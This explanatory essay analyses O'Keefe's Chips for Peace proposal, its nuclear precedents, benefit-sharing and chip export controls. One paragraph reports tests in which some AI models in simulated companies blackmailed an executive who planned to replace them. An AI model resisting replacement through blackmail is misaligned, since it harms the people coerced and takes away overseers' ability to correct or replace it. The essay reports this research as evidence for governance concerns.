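# Chips for Peace: Cullen O'Keefe's proposal for an allied regime to govern frontier AI

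## What is Chips for Peace, and what does it take from Atoms for Peace?

Chips for Peace is a proposed international framework for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay published online by Lawfare on July 10, called on the United States and its democratic allies to jointly commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other member states, and keeping high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement. These countries have leverage because they dominate the supply of the advanced chips that frontier AI needs, and they could refuse those chips to anyone who stayed out or broke the rules.

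The leverage comes from chips. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Weights and algorithms are information that can be copied at almost no cost, whereas advanced chips are physical objects that very few firms can make, so chips are by far the easiest of the three for governments to police. Governments usually do this through export controls, laws that require their permission to send listed goods, software or services abroad. The United States was already coordinating such controls on AI chips with several allies when O'Keefe wrote.

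O'Keefe was then research director at the Institute for Law & AI. He disclosed in the essay that he had earlier worked at OpenAI, one of the leading frontier developers his regime would regulate. On a Lawfare podcast about two weeks later, he called the piece "not entirely novel" and said that it largely put together ideas already in circulation (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"*).

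### The problems O'Keefe set out to solve

O'Keefe started from the risk that AI could cause large-scale harm, through misuse or accident, and left most other AI risks aside. His main example of misuse was that a future model might help someone engineer a pathogen and turn it into a weapon. In July 2024 he wrote that current models were not very useful for this. When testers at RAND, an American research institute, used language models to plan a simulated biological attack, the answers were inconsistent, inaccurate or no better than what anyone could find online. But he worried that later models might make up for an attacker's lack of tacit knowledge (the practical skill that written instructions leave out) by troubleshooting the work as it went along.

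Within a year, Anthropic, a leading developer, could no longer give that reassurance. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons.

O'Keefe was concerned about accidents involving agents, AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. His example was an agent that books a family holiday, checking calendars, applying for visas and emailing the dog sitter. Being able to stop such a system becomes important when it runs a business or a government department, and O'Keefe saw no strong guarantee that known methods of control would work on agents smarter than humans. There is now experimental evidence for this concern too. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of sixteen models from several developers in simulated companies,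 where some of the models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but gives little indication of how common it is in ordinary use.

O'Keefe expected that if AI instead proved safe and enormously productive, the gains would concentrate in the countries that developed it first, making it harder for others to catch up. And if AI can do people's jobs, most people may struggle to earn an income, and they don't own nearly enough assets to live off. He called it a moral imperative to use the gains to lift the whole world economy. He also argued that this would serve American interests, because China was already courting developing countries with technology and aid, and the United States needed to offer an attractive alternative.

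Although a single government could, in principle, tackle both problems within its own borders, AI development is a global business and each state has reasons to regulate it lightly. Loose rules attract capital and talent, and some governments may want powerful systems of their own. If lax regulation in one country can end in a catastrophe for all of them, every state has an interest in a common minimum standard, but each also has a reason to wait for others to adopt it first. O'Keefe treated this incentive to regulate lightly as a problem in its own right, and it is why the package has to be international.

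### The nuclear bargain

The name adapts "Atoms for Peace", the title of President Dwight Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations General Assembly on December 8, 1953. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons had already ended. Eisenhower (1953) acknowledged that the Soviet Union, Britain and Canada also knew how to make them, and he expected that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn.

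Eisenhower proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allot it to peaceful work in agriculture and medicine, and especially to generating electricity in what he called the "power-starved areas of the world".

In his Atoms for Peace speech, Eisenhower recommended the plan partly because governments could begin it without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection and control. He thought that trying to set one up would bring "irritations and mutual suspicions". The speech was therefore not quite the offer of technology in exchange for inspection that people often describe. He also insisted that the Soviet Union be among the participants.

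Inspection came with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of the speech. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's statute on October 23, 1956, and it took effect on July 29, 1957. The IAEA's *History* describes a dual mission to promote and control the atom. The agency was to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and, so far as it was able, ensure that nobody used its help for a military purpose. That required safeguards, the inspections and record-keeping the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

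The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since March 1970, extended the exchange to all its members without nuclear weapons. These states promised not to acquire such weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The members that already had nuclear weapons kept them and agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

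### How the bargain worked out

The effort did better than many people had feared, judging by the number of nuclear-armed states. Forecasts of dozens did not come true, which the Federation of American Scientists credits to concerted American action. It is much harder to say whether sharing civilian technology helped or hindered that outcome.

India is the standard case against sharing civilian nuclear technology. According to the IAEA's chronology, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha told the 1956 conference on the agency's statute that every state had an "inalienable right" to produce and hold the fissile material its power programme required. The same phrase later went into the NPT. India stayed outside the treaty and conducted a nuclear test in 1974. In *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann traces the plutonium used in the test to a civilian reactor that Canada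 had supplied.

Something similar happened more slowly in Iran. While the two countries were allies, the United States gave Iran a research reactor, enriched uranium and equipment that can be used to produce plutonium, all for civilian purposes. From 1988 to 1992, long after the alliance had collapsed, Iran ran secret plutonium experiments on fuel irradiated in that reactor.

To test whether these cases were exceptions, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) compared more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation, signed between 1950 and 2000, with the record of weapons programmes. States that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced threats to their security. This was true even of aid that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann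 concluded that every form of nuclear aid carries some risk of proliferation.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) came to a nearly opposite conclusion. Fuhrmann's data cover agreements, and more than twenty of the countries that signed one on nuclear power never started building a power reactor. Miller looked at reactors instead, and found twenty-eight countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point up to 2009 and never pursued the bomb. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and of these only Argentina had a power reactor operating before its weapons programme began. Miller then compared how often states with and without reactors began to pursue weapons between 1954 and 2000, and how often those that tried since 1954 succeeded.

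| Miller's comparison | With energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction as well | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |

The middle row is awkward for Miller because it shows that states with energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start seeking a weapon. He replies that such states also tend to be richer and more industrial. After he controlled for wealth and industrial capacity, their odds of seeking a weapon were about 40 per cent higher than other states', a difference that was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity, by contrast, multiplied the odds about sevenfold. The unadjusted gap also depends heavily on Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when it began its weapons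 programme.

The success rates in the bottom row are no more reliable. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s. If that counts as an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and 28.5 per cent without. Other scholars' lists of weapons programmes do not support an advantage of that size, however North Korea is classed.

Miller concedes that events this rare give his tests limited power. The 0.17 per cent in the table is one weapons programme in 592 country-years (one country observed for one year), and the 0.51 per cent is four in 780. Coding one or two cases differently would noticeably change the comparison. So Miller has good grounds for denying that power reactors strongly drive proliferation, but his numbers cannot exclude a modest effect. They also do not refute Fuhrmann's finding about aid in general, which includes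 the training and research reactors that Miller deliberately left out.

Miller's explanation of why the link should be weak is more useful for O'Keefe's purposes. A civilian programme attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence services, so a weapons effort alongside it is harder to hide. It also leaves a country dependent on foreign suppliers, so a government caught cheating could lose its fuel. When Miller wrote, thirty-one countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states that sets common conditions for nuclear trade.

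On this account, sharing nuclear technology became safer because governments that feared its consequences spent decades attaching conditions to it. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied, and the suppliers' group did the same in 1992. Israel, North Korea and, after 1981, Iraq still avoided these conditions by pursuing weapons without the cover of a civilian power programme, and foreign intelligence was slow to realise how far they had got.

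The poorer states felt burdened by the conditions. Developing countries feared from the beginning that safeguards would split the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots", as the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* recounts. The grievance persists in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, where Zeeshan Ahmad complained that nuclear expertise "was leased" rather than shared, and that the supplier could always take it back. He pointed to decades of American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear ambitions. Pakistan did build a bomb, so Washington's suspicions had grounds. But a country deciding whether to build hospitals or universities around someone else's technology will care how easily the supplier can withdraw it, whatever the supplier's reasons.

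### What O'Keefe borrows

In the podcast, O'Keefe described his proposal as an adaptation of the "atoms for peace style deal" that the United States led in the last century. He mainly borrows the deal's exchange, in which states accept restraint and outside scrutiny in return for access to the technology. He also borrows the idea of a central body that sets standards and checks compliance, and the reliance on a scarce physical input, with chips replacing highly enriched uranium.

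O'Keefe also seems to have learned from some of the nuclear record. He acknowledged that people in the Global South understandably feel that earlier programmes fell short of their promises, and he wanted the likely recipients to shape the benefits from the start. He also warned against giving help, such as compute or model weights, that a state could keep after leaving the agreement. That is the lesson of India's Canadian reactor, though he did not mention India.

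Chips for Peace differs greatly from Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower wanted the main adversary of the United States included from the start, and he put off the question of control. O'Keefe would begin with allies who already control the chip supply, and he left open whether a country like China could join later. He suggested that the regime might at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War to deny technology to the other side. A reader going by the name would expect something closer to Eisenhower's bank than what O'Keefe proposed. He did not overstate the likeness, writing that the package draws "loose inspiration" from the NPT and the IAEA.

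## What would member states promise, and how would the regime be run?

Members of Chips for Peace would commit to safety regulation, benefit-sharing and nonproliferation. O'Keefe presented these commitments as a package because each would be hard to sustain alone. Regulating an industry and forgoing exports both cost money, and the shared benefits would compensate states for that. Nonproliferation would stop a nonmember from building the same systems with fewer precautions and undercutting everyone who had accepted the rules. He wrote less about how safety regulation supports the other two, but a government will presumably be more willing to share a powerful model with a country that has rules for handling it.

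### Safety regulation

Each member would ensure that any frontier AI system developed or deployed on its territory met common safety standards. O'Keefe wanted the standards to cover only the risk of a global catastrophe. A government would begin by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. Training a frontier model takes so much compute that this should reveal the likely developers, while leaving nearly everyone else in AI alone.

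The next step is to test each model for dangerous capabilities before anyone deploys it. A model that could not contribute meaningfully to a large-scale disaster would fall outside the regime, and each member could handle it under its own laws. If a model could contribute meaningfully, members would need clear rules on whether and how a company may release it. In many cases, O'Keefe expected basic technical safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to reduce the risk enough. Other models might need tighter restrictions, which he did not specify.

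Members would promise to follow standards that nobody has written yet. O'Keefe admitted this, explaining that the usual methods of training a model to behave well depend on people being able to judge what it does. People can manage this for a paragraph of text, but it gets harder as the work becomes too complicated for them to check. Testing before deployment also comes late, since the model already exists by then and a thief could have copied its weights.

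### Benefit-sharing

The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for other members, especially in the Global South. O'Keefe suggested a menu from which each recipient could choose:

- subsidised access to frontier models
- help with adapting models to local needs
- dedicated inference capacity, meaning computing power set aside for running finished models rather than training new ones
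- support for building up domestic expertise and institutions
- cash

He wanted recipients "in the driver's seat" partly because China might offer technology with fewer conditions attached.

Even if someone offers recipients that seat, they may not get it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) were not discussing Chips for Peace in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, but they noted that poorer countries have supplied genetic material for global health research and usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those used against pandemics. They argued that recipients need something to bargain with. India's market, for example, might be large enough for India to demand both frontier models and the means to build its own.

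*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, distinguishes three ways to share AI's benefits. Countries can share the resources that go into AI, such as compute, data and skilled people; access to finished systems; or the money that AI brings in. The options O'Keefe proposes include all three.

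Resources give a recipient the most independence, but they are useful mainly in combination, because a cluster of chips is of little use to a country without engineers to run it. Access spares the recipient the cost of developing a model, but when Dennis and colleagues wrote, a software developer's moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but about a third of the world's population lacked reliable internet access. Cash is the most flexible of the three. O'Keefe had already worked on this option as first author of the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extraordinarily large profits.

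Dennis and colleagues also identified difficulties that apply to all the routes. Benefit-sharing may be redundant if the market spreads AI anyway, and people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded free models. Such a spread would help poorer countries but weaken Chips for Peace, which depends on membership being valuable. Benefit-sharing may also be intractable, because it asks companies and governments to act against their own incentives. It may increase risks by putting dangerous capabilities in more hands. Rivalry between leading states may limit what they are willing to share, probably most when AI is most strategically important.

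The last difficulty is that a leading state could coerce other countries in two ways. It could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could supply AI systems until another country's public services depended on them, then threaten to withdraw the systems. A hostile reader could say that Chips for Peace involves the first kind of coercion, since some of what it offers is relief from controls that its own leading members impose.

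### Nonproliferation

Members would act together to stop nonmembers from developing, stealing, buying or using high-risk frontier AI, except on terms the members had set jointly. O'Keefe listed three tools for doing this. Companies holding frontier models would have to meet security standards that protect the weights from theft. On-chip mechanisms, which report or limit where and how a chip is used, might keep exported chips from being used for risky purposes, though he called this idea more speculative. Export controls could expand beyond chips and chipmaking machines to cover the weights of models known to be dangerous and large amounts of cloud computing, which a country could otherwise rent if it were barred from buying chips.

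COCOM, O'Keefe's model for the early regime, operated from 1950 to 1994. Its members kept common lists of nuclear, military and dual-use goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. They had no treaty, and decisions required unanimity. The committee itself could not punish anyone. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* recounts that the United States backed it by threatening, in a 1951 law, to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that let controlled goods through. Between 1982 and 1984, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machines for milling propellers. According to the American government, these machines made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. European members complained that Washington held up their sales while allowing similar American ones.

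O'Keefe hoped that a new regime would adopt procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of its more powerful members. Requiring unanimity would do that, but it would also let any one member block every decision. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members including Russia, which has vetoed updates to the group's control list since 2022. This is a reason to keep membership small, and Just Security's article on chipmaking equipment calls for a "CoCom 2.0" that would start with only six governments. O'Keefe wanted membership open to most states willing to follow the rules, but the more states join, the harder it becomes to give each a real say over the controls.

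### What could a departing member keep?

O'Keefe warned about help that a state could keep after leaving, so benefits would have to empower a recipient without endangering the regime if it defected. He thought the scheme's viability might depend on doing both. The benefits he lists differ greatly in how easily they can be withdrawn. A supplier can end a subsidy or close an account overnight but cannot take back an engineer's training or money already spent, though neither is much of a threat without chips.

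In this invented example, the regime offers a member either 10,000 advanced chips in a data centre on its own soil or access to 10,000 identical chips abroad that it may use only for running models. Either offer lasts five years, which is also exactly how long the chips last. The table counts compute in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip working for one year.

| What happens | Chips at home | Capacity hosted abroad |
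|---|---|---|
| Member stays for five years | 50,000 chip-years | 50,000 chip-years |
| Member leaves after one year | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Member stays, but the supplier withdraws after one year | 50,000 | 10,000 |

If the chips are at home, a member that leaves early keeps all the compute it was promised. It can also start training models, which the hosted offer did not allow. It gives up spare parts, replacement chips in the sixth year and the other members' newest models. If it expects little from these, the regime has almost no leverage over it. If the chips are hosted abroad, a member that leaves loses 40,000 chip-years at once. The host can also monitor how the member uses the chips, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model.

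But the bottom two rows are identical. If the host government changed its mind, a loyal member that had moved its hospitals and tax office onto hosted models would lose just as much as a disloyal one.

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly this can happen, though no benefit-sharing scheme was involved. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Fable and Mythos models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the provision of access to them. The ban covered even citizens of allied countries (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off all access to its newest models, Fable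 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the order on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, 2026). The models were only days old, so few customers can have come to rely on them, but a health ministry that had used them for two years would have been much worse off.

Members could soften the choice in several ways. Delivering the chips in instalments of 2,000 a year would cut what the early leaver takes with it from 40,000 chip-years to 8,000, but a loyal member would get 30,000 chip-years over the five years instead of 50,000. Members could also split the hosted capacity among several countries, so that no single host could withdraw all of it. This would probably help less against Washington, which already claims authority under its export rules over foreign products containing American technology.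 Members could also use chips that stop working unless they receive regular permission from abroad. A member could then have the chips on its own soil, but it would be about as dependent as if they were hosted abroad.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with help such as internet infrastructure and narrow AI applications for health or farming. A state that left the regime could keep this help with little danger to others. However, it may not be enough to persuade a government to accept foreign inspection.

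### Who would run the regime, and who would pay?

Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would negotiate standards, a central intergovernmental body would issue them, and each member would write them into its own law. His models were the IAEA's safety standards and the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing. He did not propose a world regulator for AI, because he thought that states would guard their sovereignty too closely to accept one and that nobody yet knew how to make one sufficiently accountable.

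Some members would need to write many new laws. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined allies' powers to control exports of AI chips and related equipment. Its *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* concludes that allies often lack equivalents of the main American powers but can generally impose some controls of their own. A gap between their rules and American rules may therefore reflect weak enforcement or unwillingness as much as missing authority.

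The regime would use three methods to check that members keep their promises. Experts from the central body would carry out inspections or evaluations, as the IAEA's do. Members would assess one another, a practice O'Keefe took from both the IAEA and FATF. The most influential members, such as the United States, would also use intelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, including abroad, to find lapses and get them corrected. A member that still did not comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

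Expulsion is a much weaker threat to a country the supply chain cannot do without than to one that imports its chips. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed for advanced AI chips, so expelling the Netherlands could hurt the remaining members as much as the Dutch. The threat would be weaker still against the United States, which would also do much of the checking. O'Keefe acknowledged part of this difficulty. He thought the regime would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development and governments regulated them in good faith. But governments might instead develop systems for their own security or regulate a national champion leniently, and he expected that making a state regulate itself would be harder.

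O'Keefe also had no solution for funding. He noted that money had been a persistent problem in multilateral arms control, that Chips for Peace would need a sizeable budget, and that states might be no more generous this time. COCOM was cheap, with 14 staff in the 1980s, but it had little ability to inspect anything and no benefits to hand out. The benefits would probably cost more than the inspections. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, as Dennis and colleagues point out. They consider alternatives, including a multilateral fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Its income would tend to grow with the industry, and so with the economic disruption that the payments would help to cushion, but the fund would still need money to buy the shares.

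### Belfield's International AI Agency

Two months after O'Keefe's essay, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) published a similar but more detailed design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposed an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield cites O'Keefe among earlier contributions and also expects the regime to begin with American allies and without China.

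Belfield would have governments step in earlier than O'Keefe would, because people often learn what a model can do only after training it. In O'Keefe's plan, governments use compute to find developers, then use tests to determine which models the regime covers. Belfield would have the amount of compute itself trigger oversight, starting at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold several governments were then using. At first, a company would notify its government before a large training run. Later it would also submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission to begin.

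Belfield's agency would also deal more directly with companies than O'Keefe's regime would. Belfield contrasts bodies like FATF, which assess whole countries, with the IAEA, which monitors particular firms and facilities, though he calls the distinction a spectrum. He models his agency on the IAEA. It would check data centres remotely at first and perhaps send inspectors eventually. O'Keefe would also use international inspectors, but he leaves most of the supervision to national governments.

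His trade restrictions are narrower than O'Keefe's, however, covering only state-of-the-art AI chips and the equipment for making them. He estimates that roughly one in 400,000 chips is of this kind. The Secure Chips Agreement does not cover model weights. Benefit-sharing is also a smaller part of his plan. The agency would help countries with skills and computing infrastructure, but the main reward for compliance is permission to import chips.

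Those chips would then be in the importing state, which could keep them if it left the regime. Belfield replies that advanced chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the invented state's 10,000 chips could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 58 days, based on Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ operations. He thought that a frontier model in 2030 might take 10,000 times as much, which would take the same cluster nearly 1,600 years. The state would therefore fall far behind the frontier, but its chips could still do whatever they could do on the day it left, and that might be enough to build or run something dangerous. Belfield's reply addresses the risk of a commercial rival better than it addresses the catastrophes that worried O'Keefe.

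Belfield also goes beyond O'Keefe in proposing that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models together. One of his precedents is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries' contributions affected how much technology they received and how soon they got the aircraft. He ranks such a project above purely private or national ones on five of his seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. Allies that supplied chipmaking machines, expertise or cheap energy would have some leverage over the United States, which would lose more by shutting them out, but a poorer member with nothing similar to contribute would lack that protection.

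## Can the United States and its allies control who gets advanced computing power?

Members can shut others out only if they control the supply of chips. O'Keefe argued in 2024 that they do, because the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the total value of the semiconductor supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and its only major competitors were Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. He also cited ASML's monopoly on the lithography machines needed to make these chips.

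For the regime to work, frontier AI must keep needing large numbers of advanced chips, and everyone outside the alliance must remain unable to make enough of them. Members must also be willing and able to refuse exports, and someone must be able to check how exported chips are used. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the claim that outsiders can't make enough chips much better than it supports the claims about exports and checking.

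### Does frontier AI need so many chips?

Belfield argues that frontier training is a good target for control because it is expensive, hard to hide and dependent on very few suppliers. He estimated that if past growth continued to 2030, the largest training run would need about five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips equivalent to the H100, a 2022 chip from the American company Nvidia that analysts use as a unit of compute. It would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which very few companies could raise. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

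Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. So far, demand for compute has kept growing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some of those chips run models for customers rather than train them, so sales are only indirect evidence of how much compute training requires.

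### Can anyone else make them?

China probably can't make its own AI chips in large enough numbers before 2030. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for tighter controls on China, cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4 per cent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures match McGuire's high case, which assumes twice as many Huawei chips as his median case. Epoch AI later made its own estimate for 2026, based on how much memory Huawei could obtain.

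| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | under 4% | no comparable figure |

Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei, and Nvidia's chips are far more powerful on average. In H100 equivalents, Nvidia's output would be 23 million and Huawei's 880,000. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's output would be only 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The allied supply also includes chips from Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips and shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

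Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch estimates that 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 rely on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times China's own supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent. Epoch also expects China to lack its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

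Some of Huawei's earlier output came from allied factories. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024. An alliance can therefore hold a near-monopoly on production and still supply the country it is trying to exclude.

The gap is also smaller for running models than for training them. At the prices Epoch assumes, Huawei's latest chip offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a leading Nvidia chip, and bandwidth often limits how fast a model can answer users. A country cut off from Nvidia would struggle to train a frontier model, but could still run one it had stolen or downloaded.

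### Will the suppliers refuse to sell?

The United States has changed its policy on selling AI chips to China several times. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened version of its H200 chip, to comply with American limits on those sales. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales to China by requiring a licence. It reversed course in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. On December 8 it announced that it would allow sales of the H200 itself, which McGuire estimates has more than six times the H20's processing power. The government would take 25 per cent of those sales through a tariff.

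McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far lower. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees American export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales were low even though Kessler had pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people who spoke to The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

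Beijing was refusing most of the chips. In August it let in limited numbers for the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter before announcing in November that it had stopped (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips.

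After refusing the H20, China was offered a better chip and turned most of those away too. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. This explanation fits the second refusal better than McGuire's earlier view that refusing the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips.

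This is awkward for O'Keefe's proposal, because the country that would lead the regime was willing to sell powerful chips to its main rival for a share of the proceeds. The procedures he wanted for checking powerful members would have to keep them from selling too much as well as from controlling too much.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Indictments and investigative reporting alone suggest that the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100 chips had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch's median estimate, which includes undetected cases, is 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records also hint at smuggling, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the corresponding exports (Epoch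 AI's *Geopolitics of AI*).

Smuggled chips matter a lot to China but change the global balance much less. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's total, its share would be roughly 7 or 8 per cent.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese firms (Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into whether Megaspeed broke export rules (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). Grunewald estimates that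 smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Anthropic complained in May 2026 that American controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A rule in force since November 19 is meant to close that gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion.

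The threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million points on a regulatory measure of processing performance. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At 400 trillion operations a second each, they would take more than two years to repeat the training of GPT-4, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer needs. It applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it simply by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. It is too early to know how well the rule works. Exporters still have to identify their customers' customers, and a company like Megaspeed can appear Singaporean in its corporate records.

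### Learning from the models themselves

A developer short of chips can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic describes Chinese labs opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American providers, collecting the models' answers in bulk and training on them. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called this a shortcut that saves the labs from building their own training data. Anthropic has a stake in this account, because it sells models that these labs want to copy and was lobbying for tighter controls.

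In May 2026, Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months", while admitting that such estimates are uncertain. That lead is small given how few chips China makes. Anthropic attributes China's progress to talented researchers, smuggled and rented chips, and distillation, but it is hard to say how much each contributes. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs now tend to keep their best models private. If so, the open-weight models may be further behind.

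None of O'Keefe's three nonproliferation tools is well suited to stopping distillation. Security standards protect a model's weights, but a distiller needs only its answers. Chip controls help somewhat, because distillation still takes some compute. Benefit-sharing could make the problem worse. If dozens of member states received subsidised access to frontier models, foreign labs would have many more accounts through which to hide their activity. Providers would have to check customers in those countries more closely, which the recipients might reasonably resent.

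### Can anyone check how a chip is used?

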